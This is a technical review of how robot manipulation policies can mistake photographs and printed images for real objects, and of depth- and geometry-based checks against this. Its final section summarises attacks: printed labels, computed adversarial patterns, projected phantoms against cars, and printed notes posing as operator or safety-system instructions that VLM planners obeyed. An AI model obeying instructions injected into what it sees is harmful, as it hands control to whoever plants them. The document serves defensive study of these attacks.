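Experiments with stereo cameras suggest the same. In *ExStereo*, Liu and colleagues calculated a point cloud from a stereo pair, rendered it from above and from three sides, and gave the renderings to π0.5's action expert. The resulting policy succeeded in 50 of 60 trials across three real tasks, compared with 16 for π0.5 using colour images alone. StereoVLA, which takes features from a stereo network without reconstructing the scene, succeeded in only 11, though the comparison is not entirely fair because π0.5 had much more pretraining. But when the group passed stereo features to π0.5's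 own vision-language model, success on two simulated tasks also fell, from about 59% and 61% to 32% and 20%. Giving the reconstructed shape to the action expert instead raised success to about 67% and 72%.

ExStereo's renderings contain positions and distances but no colour, and the software sets the height of the tabletop to zero. A photograph lying on the table would be almost invisible in them, while a real apple would stand out from the side. But the vision-language model would still receive a colour image that appeared to show an apple. The group did not test how the policy behaves when the two inputs conflict.

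### When colour and geometry disagree

In ordinary demonstrations, colour and geometry agree. Wherever the image shows an apple, the depth readings show a rounded lump. A policy can therefore reproduce the operator's movements by relying mostly on either one, and training does little to teach it what to do if they conflict.

Tang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *DIPOLE*, describe a related problem called modality collapse, in which a policy relies on whichever input is easier to learn from. They explain it with the chain rule. Suppose an encoder with parameters θ turns the point cloud into features z, and the policy combines these with colour features to form c. The training signal that reaches the point-cloud encoder is then

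∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂c) · (∂c/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ).

If colour alone predicts the operator's actions well, c may come to depend very little on z. The middle factor, and therefore the whole product, is then close to zero, so the encoder learns almost nothing. Such a policy could reach for a photograph even though its inputs include a point cloud. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026) describes a similar shortcut, in which a VLA relies on sensors that are uninformative at that moment.

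Adding colour can also harm a policy that works well from shape alone. Li and colleagues report simulation results for 3D Diffusion Policy, which normally receives only a point cloud. Adding colour images lowered its success on 12 of 14 tasks with 20 demonstrations per task, and on seven with 50. With 50 demonstrations, success at adjusting a bottle fell from 70.7% to 27.7%. Modality collapse is one possible explanation. Another is that the policy had to learn to use more inputs from the same small number of demonstrations.

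In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) come closest to directly testing what happens when colour and depth conflict. They trained policies to pick up and stack cubes in simulation using both inputs. At test time, they replaced the depth maps with maps from a different scene, while the colour images still showed where the cubes were. For policies trained with complete depth maps, success rates fell by 8 to 33 percentage points, so depth clearly affected their movements.

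By contrast, policies trained on depth maps with gaps mostly learned to ignore depth. The group copied the rate of missing readings from a real wrist camera, which left about 16% of the wrist image without depth. Switching to another scene's depth lowered these policies' success by at most 2.4 points, and having depth gave them no clear advantage over policies trained on colour alone.

Gaps in the depth map did much more harm than inaccurate readings. Depth input kept most of its benefit even when the noise was 20 times that of the real camera, an error of about 4.5 millimetres. A real apple is about 80 millimetres taller than a printed one, so even an imprecise sensor could distinguish them. The greater risk is that the policy has learned to ignore the sensor. Each depth map in the experiment came with a mask that marked the missing pixels. Filling the gaps and marking those pixels as valid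 restored most of the benefit.

These were small policies, not VLAs. The results also don't show which input a policy followed when the two conflicted, because a robot that froze and one that reached for the wrong place would both count as failures.

Relying on colour is sometimes the right choice. Chen and colleagues tested several policies on closing a drawer whose transparent material gave poor depth readings. A policy that used only geometry succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, PointACT in 7, and two colour-only VLAs in 9. Training on objects like this could teach a policy to rely on colour wherever depth is missing, which would be unhelpful with a photo on a glass-fronted screen.

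Colour can enter through the point cloud as well. Each point in PointACT's input has three numbers for its position and three for its colour, so a photographed apple would appear as a flat red patch. A policy might learn to respond mostly to the redness and only weakly to the flatness. When Chen and colleagues removed the ordinary images, success on the ten simulated tasks fell only from 82.3% to 79.8%, but the points were still coloured, so this doesn't show that the policy relied on shape.

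Tang and colleagues try to prevent modality collapse by randomly hiding the colour features or the point-cloud features during training, so that the policy has to learn from both. This raised success from 67% to 95% on one simulated box-closing task under unfamiliar conditions. In a harder version of the task, the difference was small (93% and 95%).

The method may not do much to stop a policy from reaching for pictures, though. It teaches the policy to act when one input is missing, which includes reaching for an apple that only the colour image shows. It never pairs a colour image of an apple with a point cloud of a bare table, where the correct action would be to stay still. A simulator could easily generate such pairs, but no published policy seems to have trained on them. They would also make a good test, because the colour image and the point cloud would clearly conflict without any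 need for printed photographs.

### Depth and empty grasps

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, November 2026) found that depth images sharply reduced empty grasps by robot agents built on GPT-6 Astra. The researchers ran several versions of the agent once on each of RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. A separate model reviewed the videos and logs and counted an empty grasp each time the gripper closed on an object but failed to hold it. The last column of the table gives the average score out of 100 on a larger set of 111 episodes.

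| Version | Empty grasps | Dropped objects | Failed fine placements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No depth | 41 | 31 | 18 | 39.8 |
| Depth from the simulator | 17 | 33 | 15 | 46.0 |
| Depth predicted from single images | 16 | 28 | 7 | 42.4 |

The predicted depth worked about as well as the exact depth for avoiding empty grasps, even though its distances were wrong by tens of centimetres. In six test frames, its correlation with the true distances was about 0.99, so the agent could still see which things were nearer. The agent did not clearly drop fewer objects, which makes sense if depth mainly helps it move the gripper to the right place.

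The depth images may not be the only cause of the result, because the versions with depth also received text giving the cameras' positions, the gap between the fingers and the points of contact. The result also seems to depend on how the input is presented. When the group put the predicted depth into a panel of smaller images and added suggested grasps, the count rose from 16 to 34. Each version was run only once, so some of that difference could be chance.

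The agent was usually trying to pick up a real object and had misjudged its position, so the fall from 41 to 17 or 16 does not show that it reached for pictures less often. None of the 42 tasks tests whether it would leave a picture alone. Depth predicted from single images is especially uncertain here, because the network may predict raised shapes in a flat photograph.

Depth input can improve a robot's aim without indicating whether there is anything to grasp. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents with depth scored 17.3 points higher on average than colour-only agents on three simulated tasks. In the toast-making task, both kinds of agent used a vision-language model to choose points in the image. The agent with depth converted each point into a position in space, while the other used constants for quantities such as grasp height. If the model chose a point on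 a photograph of an apple, the conversion would accurately locate that point on the tabletop, and the arm could still reach for the picture.

### A learned response without a guarantee

The main objection to relying on three-dimensional input is that a learned sensitivity to depth is hard to inspect and doesn't guarantee that a policy will ignore pictures. PointVLA and GP3 output movements, not a judgement about whether an object is present. If PointVLA stays still in front of one photo, an engineer can't tell from its output how flat something must be before the policy ignores it. Training it on a new task might also change that threshold without any visible sign.

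A carton with an apple printed on it would be a particularly difficult case, because the carton is a solid object and depth readings would not rule out grasping it. To avoid the error, the policy would have to recognise that the shape was a box, not an apple. PointVLA would have to do this from 128 numbers that describe the whole scene.

Engineers can still test how much a policy uses depth, for instance by swapping its depth maps, as Rasool and colleagues did. This would reveal a policy that ignores its depth sensor altogether. It would not show whether depth would outweigh colour for a particular photograph, so engineers would also need to test the policy with pictures.

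An advantage of a learned response is that it does not need a hand-set threshold. A rule that ignored everything less than two centimetres tall would reject a photograph of an apple, but also a real bank card. A policy trained on both could in principle learn to pick up the card and leave the photograph alone.

A policy can also respond to depth throughout the movement. A print that looks convincing from across the table may become easier to recognise as a picture as the wrist cameras get closer and see it from new angles. How soon the robot reacts depends on how often the policy predicts new actions. PointVLA predicts 50 actions at a time, and its demonstrations for the arms in the picture test contain 15 actions per second. If the robot carried out all 50 before predicting again, it would move for more than three seconds without using new depth readings.

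These advantages make three-dimensional input worth having, but they depend on what the policy has learned. If a robot must not reach for pictures, it would be safer to add a separate check that can stop the arm and whose measurements an engineer can see.

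## How can a separate geometric check catch a grasp aimed at a picture?

Before the gripper closes, software can measure the shape of whatever is at the planned grasp point and compare it with the shape of the target object. An apple photograph lying on a table should fail this comparison because it is flat. A carton with an apple printed on it is harder to catch, and the check may wrongly reject some real objects, such as bank cards and wineglasses. Several robot systems already use parts of such a check, but none seems to have been tested on a picture in published work.

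### From planned grasp to decision

The check runs between the policy and the arm, in seven steps:

1. Take the planned position and direction of the grasp, the opening of the gripper and the name of the target.
2. Collect the measured three-dimensional points around that position.
3. Fit a plane to the support surface, using points around the target rather than on it.
4. Calculate how far the points at the target rise above the plane.
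5. Count the points in the space that the fingers will sweep as they close.
6. Compare the size and shape of the solid found there with those of the named object.
7. Proceed if the measurements fit, refuse if they clearly don't, and look again if they are missing or borderline.

With a separate grasp planner, the position in step 1 is already available. A VLA outputs only a series of movements, so the software has to find the first command to close the gripper and calculate where the hand will be at that moment. If the current series has no such command, the software waits for the next series.

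The RANSAC method works well for step 3, and Yao and colleagues used it to fit planes around the pictures in their training videos. It picks three points at random, calculates the plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to that plane. After many repetitions, it keeps the plane with the most points nearby and refits it to those points, so a mug standing next to the target has little effect on the result.

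If the plane is αx + βy + γz + δ = 0, the height of a point (x, y, z) above it is

h = (αx + βy + γz + δ) / √(α² + β² + γ²),

with the signs of the coefficients chosen so that points above the table have positive heights. In the earlier example, a camera looks straight down from 840 mm above the table, so h is simply 840 − z. The top of the apple is 760 mm from the camera, which gives a height of 80 mm. Every point on the print has a height of 0 mm. A threshold of 10 mm would separate them easily.

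Step 5 needs some care because an overhead camera sees only the upper half of the apple. If the software counts only points less than 40 mm above the table, it will find none for a real apple either.

The direction of the surface can also show whether there is anything to squeeze. Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroDexGrasp*, use this idea in a system that plans grasps for multi-fingered hands. For each contact point, the software calculates

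(n · F) / (|n| |F|),

where n is the direction the surface faces and F points along the line between thumb and index finger. On the side of an apple, the surface faces along that line and the result is close to 1. A print on a table faces straight up while the fingers squeeze horizontally, so the result is 0. ZeroDexGrasp responds to a poor contact by choosing another one, which would be no use with a photograph. The software also has to be able to refuse.

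The check should also be able to abstain when it can't tell whether an object is real. Karim and colleagues tested their method for recognising displays and mirrors in simulated scenes, including some where no available camera movement could settle the question. In those cases, one version gave a confident answer 76% of the time when it had to choose, and never when it could abstain.

### Using two views

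A depth sensor can supply the distances directly. Two colour cameras can supply them through parallax, using the earlier stereo formula rearranged to give the disparity,

d = f · B / Z.

With f = 600 pixels and a baseline B (the distance between the cameras) of 50 mm, the apple's top has a disparity of 600 × 50 / 760, or about 39.5 pixels. The print has a disparity of 600 × 50 / 840, or about 35.7 pixels. A single wrist camera gives the same disparities if the arm moves it 50 mm sideways and the scene stays still.

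The difference of 3.8 pixels is easy to measure on a surface with plenty of detail. However, a one-pixel error changes the calculated distance to the table by about 24 mm, so a 10 mm threshold requires matching accurate to well under half a pixel. A larger movement helps, because the apple's top and the print differ by 15 pixels if the arm moves the camera 200 mm.

Comparing the target with the table around it is safer than relying on absolute distances. If the arm moved the camera 51 mm instead of 50, the table would seem about 16 mm too close. The apple would seem too close by nearly the same amount, so its calculated height would still be about 78 mm.

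Another test needs no distances at all. When a camera photographs a flat surface from two positions, a single plane-to-plane mapping, called a homography, links the two images. Let p and p′ be the positions of the same point in the two images, each written with a 1 as a third coordinate. Then p′ is proportional to Hp, with

H = K (R + t nᵀ / D) K⁻¹.

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t describe the camera's rotation and shift, n is a unit vector perpendicular to the surface, and D is the surface's distance from the first camera position. Software can calculate H from four matched points, provided no three lie on a line, then test H on the remaining points.

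In the apple example, the mapping for the table shifts every point by 35.7 pixels, and the whole print follows it. The visible part of a real apple shifts by between 37.5 pixels at its widest part and 39.5 at the top, so no single mapping fits both the apple and the table. This test works only if the camera changes position. If the camera only rotates, t is zero, D drops out of the formula, and solid objects follow the same mapping as flat ones. The test also has to compare the target with its surroundings, not just check whether it is flat, because the top of a box follows a single mapping too, though a different one from the table's.

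Karim and colleagues tried a version of this test on real pictures, though without a robot arm. As in their monitor test, the software compared predictions of the second image, one based on a flat panel and the other on shapes that a depth network had estimated from the first image. With two cameras 63 mm apart, the test was inconclusive in 74% of cases involving printed sheets on a table and correct in 64% of the rest. Many of the inconclusive cases may have been harmless, because the depth network often estimated the sheet to be nearly flat, which would have made the two predictions almost the same.

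Larger camera movements almost always produced a decision. In scenes photographed from several positions, typically about 20 cm apart, the software was right in only 64% of the cases where the two predictions put the surface in clearly different places. Every mistake was accepting a flat picture as real depth, the worse error for a robot about to grasp. Mistakes were more common where the camera's position was less certain. A robot arm may do better, because its joint sensors record where the wrist camera is. The arm probably doesn't need to plan the movement carefully, since five ways of choosing one differed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

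### A picture on a carton

Suppose a juice carton lies on its back with a printed apple facing the camera. Lying this way, the carton is 65 mm tall, 95 mm wide and 200 mm long. Its top is well above the table, its sides face the fingers, and plenty of points lie between the fingers, so it passes every test up to step 5. Only comparing its size and shape with those of an apple can reveal the mistake.

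The comparison has to cover the whole object that the picture is printed on. If the software collects only the points inside the outline of the printed apple, it will measure a width of about 80 mm, as it would for a real apple. It has to follow the surface beyond the outline to find that the object is 200 mm long.

Seen from above, the surface drops about 40 mm to the table at the edge of a real apple but stays level at the edge of the printed one. Step 3 can use this difference by fitting the plane to a narrow ring around the outline. The ring around the printed apple lies on the carton, so the apple's measured height is zero. But if the picture fills the whole face of the carton, there is no carton around it for the ring to lie on. Karim and colleagues had a similar problem with monitors that filled most of the image. Their software fitted the plane to the wall behind the screen, and was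 right in only 2.5% of the cases where it gave an answer.

Curvature can help with printed cartons, but it is harder to measure. Over the middle 60 mm of the apple, the surface drops about 14 mm from the top. From the overhead camera with a 50 mm baseline, that drop produces a difference of only 0.7 pixels, compared with 3.8 for the height of the whole apple. Lowering the wrist camera to 300 mm above the apple would increase the difference to about 4 pixels. A set-up that reliably catches loose photographs may therefore miss printed cartons unless the robot moves a camera closer.

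The software also needs the expected size of the named object. A warehouse could use the dimensions in its product catalogue, which would work well for cartons. Apples vary more in size, so the limits would have to be loose, and a cube-shaped box of about the right size would pass unless the software also checked for roundness. The same data can prevent a wrong refusal. If the robot's task is to fetch the juice, an object measuring 65 by 95 by 200 mm matches the carton and should pass.

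### Thin, transparent and reflective things

A bank card is 0.76 mm thick, so a 10 mm threshold would reject it. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the card's disparity differs from the table's by only about 0.03 pixels. If the robot has to fetch a bank card, the expected height should be set close to zero, but then a life-size print of a card would also pass, and an ordinary depth camera could not tell the card from the print.

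Refusing to pinch a card from above is often right even when the card is real, because the fingers have little to hold. *FlatLab* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies other ways to pick up flat objects, using more than 100 of them in simulation. Its robots push small, stiff objects to the edge of the table, lift large ones with two arms, and squeeze cloth into a fold. The system chooses a method from the object's point cloud, without using colour. A check that finds something low could therefore trigger a different kind of grasp instead of a refusal, provided the named object can be flat. Pushing may also help distinguish a real card from a picture printed on the tabletop, because only the card would slide, but it wouldn't rule out a loose photograph, which slides too.

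Transparent objects cause two kinds of error. If the sensor gets no reading from a wineglass, the check can detect the missing data and take another reading. If light passes through the glass and returns from the table, the sensor reports a flat table, and the check may reject a real object with high confidence.

Software can repair some of these readings. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a robot that could not grasp a transparent storage box using raw sensor depth, but succeeded in 10 of 20 trials after a network corrected the depth map. But a network that fills gaps using the colour image might turn a photo behind the glass front of a screen into a raised object. There seems to be no published test of this.

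A screen can also pass a simple height test. A 30 mm thick monitor lying on its back exceeds a 10 mm threshold wherever the software measures its height. A better test would require at least half the expected height of the named object, or 40 mm for an 80 mm apple.

Reflections can also pass the geometric check. In a mirrored tabletop, the top of the reflected apple has a height of −80 mm, and software that ignored the sign would accept it. An upright mirror is worse, because the reflected table continues in the same plane as the real one. The reflected apple appears to stand on it, 80 mm tall, with the right shape and parallax, and would pass every step. Software can discard points beyond the edge of the table, which removes reflections in a mirror standing at the edge but not in one standing further in.

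### Depth that a picture can distort

A robot with a single fixed colour camera might get its distances from a network that estimates depth from one image. This undermines the check, because it then depends on the same image as the policy, and a photograph in the scene may mislead both.

Yao and colleagues compared several methods on printed, painted and displayed pictures, and on a separate dataset with transparent objects. The table gives the percentage of pixels where each method's disparity was off by more than five pixels. The last two columns come from the separate dataset.

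| Method | Images used | Pictures and screens | Transparent surfaces | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One | 31 | 51 | 19 |
| Depth Pro, rescaled to fit the true distances | One | 25 | 40 | 23 |
| VGGT | Multiple | 37 | 56 | 12 |
| RAFT-Stereo | Two | 3 | 47 | 9 |
| The group's combined method | Two | 4 | 36 | 4 |

Yao and colleagues found that VGGT did worse on pictures than either single-image network because it relied heavily on what a scene usually looks like. (GP3's version had extra training on robot scenes.) RAFT-Stereo explicitly matches points between the two images, which makes it a much better choice for pictures. The combined method uses a vision-language model to determine where to rely on stereo matching and where on a single-image estimate. It did best on transparent surfaces but still often failed there.

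Some current robot agents rely on such networks. Wang and colleagues' GPT-6 agent used depth predicted by Depth Pro, one of the networks in which Nguyen and colleagues found false relief on flat surfaces. Pictures can also create false hollows. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduced 26 test scenes with flat patterns, some of which look like holes in a wall or floor. If a network placed part of the table too low, flat things around that part would seem raised.

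Nguyen and colleagues trained Depth Anything V2 to handle street paintings and murals, which reduced its error rate on Yao and colleagues' pictures from 31% to about 7%. But when they left out the part of the training that preserved ordinary depth estimates, the network also distorted the depth of real objects, so a check that used that version might reject real apples.

### Robots that already check geometry

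The system in *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026) is the closest to the procedure described here. A vision-language model labels the objects on the table, and a language model picks the one that fits the instruction. The system then uses size checks to compare this choice with the measured scene. It plans the grasp from the target's three-dimensional points and rules out grasps that are too wide for the gripper.

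The group tested the system in 18 simulated set-ups with a different gripper or a rotated coordinate frame. It succeeded in 268 of 360 episodes, compared with 76 for the best of eight VLAs. Most of this advantage probably comes from measuring each set-up before starting, which the VLAs did not do. In a more relevant comparison, the group replaced measured depth with estimates from Depth Anything V2, and successes fell from 50 to 20 of 60 episodes.

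None of the tests involved pictures, and the group did not try removing the size checks. The system uses depth as well as colour to find objects, so a photograph on the table might never become a candidate, though a printed carton would.

The results also show how much a geometric method depends on an accurate model of the equipment. In one set-up with a distorted lens and other changes, the system succeeded in 16 of 20 episodes when it accounted for the distortion and in 1 of 20 when it ignored it. A distorted lens can make a flat table look curved, and a height test could mistake the curve for an object. The system failed in all 20 episodes with a gripper whose fingertips close along an arc, because it did not model that motion. Step 5 would also miscalculate the space that such a gripper's fingers sweep.

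Ren, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA*, used geometric checks on a real humanoid robot. Their system, POT-VLA, finds each object in the colour image and uses depth readings to record its position and size. Both the policy and the checking software use these records. Each check compares a measured quantity, such as the distance between the hand and a cup, with a threshold, and the result must hold for a set time. If an object is hidden or its record is unreliable, the result is "uncertain" and the robot looks again.

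POT-VLA succeeded in 71 of 80 trials across eight kinds of task, compared with 39 for the same policy without the records or checks. On four of the harder tasks, adding only the checks raised success from 15 to 22 of 40 trials, which could be chance. Giving the policy only the records raised it to 31, and using both raised it to 34. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the policy where things were rather than from catching its mistakes.

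The published checks test relations between objects, such as whether a ball is in a basket, but not whether something labelled "apple" has the shape of an apple. The records already contain each object's size in three dimensions, so it would be easy to add a rule that an apple must be at least 40 mm tall.

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, instead trained a verifier, a network that predicts whether a VLA's next few movements are worth carrying out. It receives the camera image, the instruction, the robot's state and the proposed movements, but no measured depth. In LIBERO simulations, it caught 98% of bad movements and wrongly rejected 4.9% of good ones. Average success across four groups of tasks rose from 30.8% to 37.6%, and each check took about 0.18 seconds.

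Such a verifier can catch mistakes that have nothing to do with shape, such as a movement likely to drop an object. It is less promising for pictures, because a reach for a photographed apple would look much like a good reach in the colour image, and the training data apparently included no pictures that the robot should have left alone. Pre-VLA also carries out the best-scoring option if it rejects five attempts in a row, and with a photograph, all five might be reaches for the same picture.

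### False alarms, second looks and touch

If few grasps are aimed at pictures, most rejections will be wrong even when the check is accurate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 grasps are aimed at pictures, and that the check catches 95% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. On average it stops 9.5 grasps at pictures and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 good ones, so about 84% of its rejections are wrong. If 10% of grasps were aimed at pictures, as might happen in a shop full of printed packaging, about 32% of rejections would be wrong.

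Pre-VLA's rejections would also be less reliable if bad movements were rarer. In the group's test, 72% of rejections were correct, and the reported error rates imply that about 11% of the movements were bad. If only 1% had been bad, about 17% of the rejections would have been correct at the same error rates.

These mistakes do much less harm if the robot responds to a rejection by looking again instead of refusing. Suppose it takes a second look after each of the 59 rejections, with the same error rates, and refuses only if the target fails twice. It would then refuse about 9 grasps at pictures and 2.5 good ones, so about 22% of refusals would be wrong. It would also miss about one picture in ten instead of one in twenty. This assumes that the two looks fail independently, but a wineglass that is invisible to the sensor from one side will probably be invisible from the other, so a different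 kind of measurement may help more than a repeat.

A side view is often a good choice. *InSight* (2026), a system with which robots learn new skills, uses a vision-language model to check whether a movement is complete. The model's prompt includes an instruction to judge height from a side camera, because views from above can hide a large vertical gap. From a camera near table level, an apple is 80 mm tall, while a photograph is at most a thin line. The side view could also expose a flat print to a system with only colour cameras.

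The robot can also touch the target lightly before trying to grasp it. The arm slowly lowers its closed gripper and stops at the first contact. If that happens about 80 mm above the table, something solid is there. If the gripper reaches the table, the target is either a picture or too thin to grasp from above. Touch works on glass, and on a mirrored tabletop the gripper would meet the surface instead of the reflection. But touching takes time and could roll an apple away or knock over a wineglass.

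Hwang and colleagues already use touch to measure the height of the table. Without it, their system succeeded in 44 of 60 episodes instead of 50, which was not a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Checking the target by touch too would require a reliable way to detect light contact. It would not help much with a printed carton, because the gripper would touch cardboard at 65 mm, which is also a plausible height for a small apple.

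## Can pictures and patterns be placed to mislead a robot on purpose?

Researchers have deliberately misled robots with printed words and specially computed patterns, mostly in simulation. An ordinary picture would take less skill, but nobody appears to have measured how well one works when placed to mislead a robot. A defence against one of these methods may do nothing against the others.

### A picture, a word or a pattern

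Someone who wants to stop a robot from fetching an apple could lay a photograph of an apple on the table, label a tin of soup "apple", or put down a sheet with a pattern that a computer has adjusted to disturb the robot's policy.

| Thing in view | What the person needs | Where the robot may end up | Semantic hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the target | A photograph and a guess at what the robot will fetch | At nothing, or holding whatever carries the picture | Yes |
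| Printed name of the target | A printer and the same guess | At the wrong object, or at the label itself | No |
| Computed pattern | Usually full access to the policy or a similar one | At the wrong object, or failing in some other way | No |

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes two levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate how its output changes with its input, while a black-box attacker sees only what the model does. Trying to mislead a robot with a photograph or a label requires neither kind of access. Attackers usually compute a pattern using white-box access to one policy, but the pattern may also work on other policies, which researchers call transfer.

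Only the photograph causes semantic hallucination in the strict sense, because a label doesn't look like an apple and the pattern doesn't have to look like anything.

### Printed words

In *Not What You Asked For* (May 2026), Iranmanesh and Liu tested how printed words affect a simulated household robot. The robot had to find an object in a furnished home, pick it up and deliver it. They put a sticker with the object's name on a flat surface along the robot's expected route, so that the robot would see the sticker before the object.

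The standard version of this robot uses a detector that printed words do not affect. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and let it overrule the detector, because many other robots rely on similar models. They therefore demonstrated a weakness that they had built into this robot, but they also misled a separate navigation system that already used CLIP.

Without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 episodes and did everything but the final placement in another 49. The test used these 59 episodes. With a sticker in the scene, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them, or 68%. In 37 it picked up the sticker, and in the other three it picked up a knife in front of it.

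The simulator counted a pick whenever the robot was close enough, without modelling contact, so a real gripper might often have grasped nothing. The robot therefore usually ended up reaching for something flat, much like reaching for a photograph. Iranmanesh and Liu did not test pictures by replacing the printed names with photographs of the objects, but CLIP would probably match a photograph of a cup with the word "cup" too.

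A stricter cut-off would not have solved the problem, because a legible sticker could score as high as the real object. The robot accepted anything that CLIP scored at least 0.28 for its match with the target's name. Ordinary objects scored 0.17 to 0.25, and the real target scored 0.28 to 0.30.

The robot also stored its first identification in a map and did not check it again. In several episodes it saw the sticker, explored for a few seconds, then came back to pick it up. Iranmanesh and Liu propose three remedies but test none. The robot could confirm an object's identity from several viewpoints, treat anything with printed text as uncertain, or identify the object again just before grasping. Another look with the same classifier might not help much, because the sticker was still in view when the robot picked it up.

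A geometric check would probably have done better here, because the robot already had depth readings and a sticker doesn't have the shape of a cup. But a tin about the size of a cup, with the same sticker on it, might well have passed the check.

Misleading words can also disrupt VLAs, which have no separate classifier. *VLA-RISK*, a benchmark submitted to ICLR 2026, adds such words to camera images in simulated robot tasks and recorded driving scenes. When the words misnamed an object, OpenVLA's success on simple manipulation fell from 72.5% to 31.0% over 200 episodes. Words for the wrong action or direction had a similar effect. In another task, the robot had to choose a painting from a description, so reaching for a picture was correct. Misnaming reduced success on this task from 78% to 63% for OpenVLA and from 58% to 42% for π0, over 64 episodes each.

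These figures don't show whether the robots went for the misnamed objects, because the benchmark counts only completed tasks. The words also covered part of the image, and the main results don't include a comparison with meaningless text. Software drew the words directly on the images, so a real label, seen at an angle or under glare, might have less effect.

A printed note can also give the robot a false instruction. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets in a real workspace, with a printed note on the table. They asked three vision-language models to plan the robot's next move, but no robot carried out the plans. GPT-4o followed the note in 27.0% of 1,800 trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%.

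Notes that resembled ordinary signs never worked, while notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system worked most often. In 99.9% of the successful trials, the model mentioned the note when explaining its plan. The models had mostly read the scene correctly and obeyed the wrong instruction, so better depth perception would not have helped.

### Computed patterns

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, tested a printed pattern on a real robot arm. They told the arm to pick up a toy bee, which it did in all 15 trials without the pattern. With the pattern on a nearby wall, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 79%, but the pattern clearly had an effect.

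The group had full access to the policy. In simulation, they also tested patterns made for one VLA on a variant of the same model. The best pattern made the original model pick up the attacker's chosen object 73% of the time, but it worked on the variant only 12% of the time. Rewording the user's instruction reduced the rate on the original model to about 20%, so at least some of these patterns are fragile.

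Patterns that only have to make the robot fail seem to transfer more easily between policies. In *RefCloth* (November 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested a patterned tablecloth, 60 by 40 centimetres, under the objects in simulation. They computed the pattern using one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, and tested the same cloth on others. The table shows success rates in per cent. RoboTwin, like LIBERO, is a set of simulated tasks. The random patterns had about the same strength as the computed one.

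| Policy and tasks | No cloth | Plain cloth | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 89.8 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 13.3 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 94.0 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 49.0 |
| X-VLA, LIBERO | Not reported | 97.7 | 97.2 | 91.4 |
| X-VLA, RoboTwin bottle task | 85.2 | 53.1 | 50.4 | 14.1 |
| X-VLA, RoboTwin hammer task | 75.0 | 57.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| π0.5 with extra training, RoboTwin bottle task | 92.2 | 82.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |

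The plain and random cloths are controls, like the matte panels in the mirror tests. The plain cloth lowered π0's success rate on LIBERO by 14 percentage points, a random pattern lowered it by about another 20, and the computed pattern by about another 43. Roughly half the damage came from the specific design, and an ordinary tablecloth might, by chance, cause some of the rest.

Transfer was uneven. The cloth barely affected X-VLA on LIBERO, perhaps because X-VLA doesn't use the image-processing network that the other policies share. But it nearly stopped X-VLA from working on the RoboTwin hammer task, where even a plain cloth had caused trouble. A pattern computed with access to X-VLA itself did reduce its success on LIBERO, to about 21%. In the last row of the table, the difference between the random and computed patterns is small enough to be due to chance.

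In recorded failures, π0.5 put milk in the basket instead of ketchup, while π0 kept moving without finishing the task. On one group of LIBERO tasks, Liu and colleagues also tested π0.5 with the pattern in only one camera's view at a time. Success fell from 98% to 88% when the pattern was only in the main camera's view, to 75% when it was only in the wrist camera's view, and to 34% when it was in both. A second camera therefore does not necessarily protect a policy if the pattern appears in both views.

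Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Patch, Many Policies* a pattern that also transfers between policies and whose position determines which object the robot handles badly. Neither result shows a robot mistaking a flat picture for a solid object. The RefCloth experiments also did not test printed cloth, so wrinkles, lighting and imperfect colours might weaken the effect.

### Projected pedestrians and road signs

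Researchers have used recognisable images of absent objects to mislead cars. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla Model X braked. They also made a Tesla stop in the middle of the road by showing a stop sign for an eighth of a second in a digital billboard advertisement. Another driver-assistance system, the Mobileye 630, gave false warnings about projected and displayed road signs. None of these attacks required access to the systems' software.

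The group built a defence that used only the car's camera. Four small neural networks separately judged the object's light, surface, surroundings and depth, and the system combined their results. In the group's tests, the defence had a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which presumably detected no pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car reacted anyway because its designers considered unnecessary braking safer than hitting someone. For a grasping robot, holding still is usually the safer choice. If its camera and depth sensor disagree about an apple, it can normally wait or look again with little harm. Requiring both sensors to agree before the robot reaches is therefore a more practical defence for a robot arm than a similar rule would be for a car.

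Later work has extended these tricks but does not show how current cars would respond. *PHANTOM* (2025) misled several object detectors in a driving simulator, using flat images that look three-dimensional from a particular viewpoint. The effect began about six to eight metres away, leaving a car little time to react. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a study of face-recognition systems, compares their weakness to the one in the phantom tests, because both kinds of system can accept an image without adequately checking depth.

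Robots with one fixed camera could also be vulnerable to viewpoint illusions, because someone could photograph the workspace from beside the camera and print a picture that looks real from that angle.

### Which defences would carry across?

Depth is probably the most useful part of the phantom defence for a robot arm, provided that a sensor measures it directly rather than a network estimating it from a single image. Judging light and surface could help with glowing screens and glossy prints but might miss a good matte print. The surroundings are less informative, because a printed apple on a kitchen table doesn't look out of place the way a stop sign inside an advertisement does.

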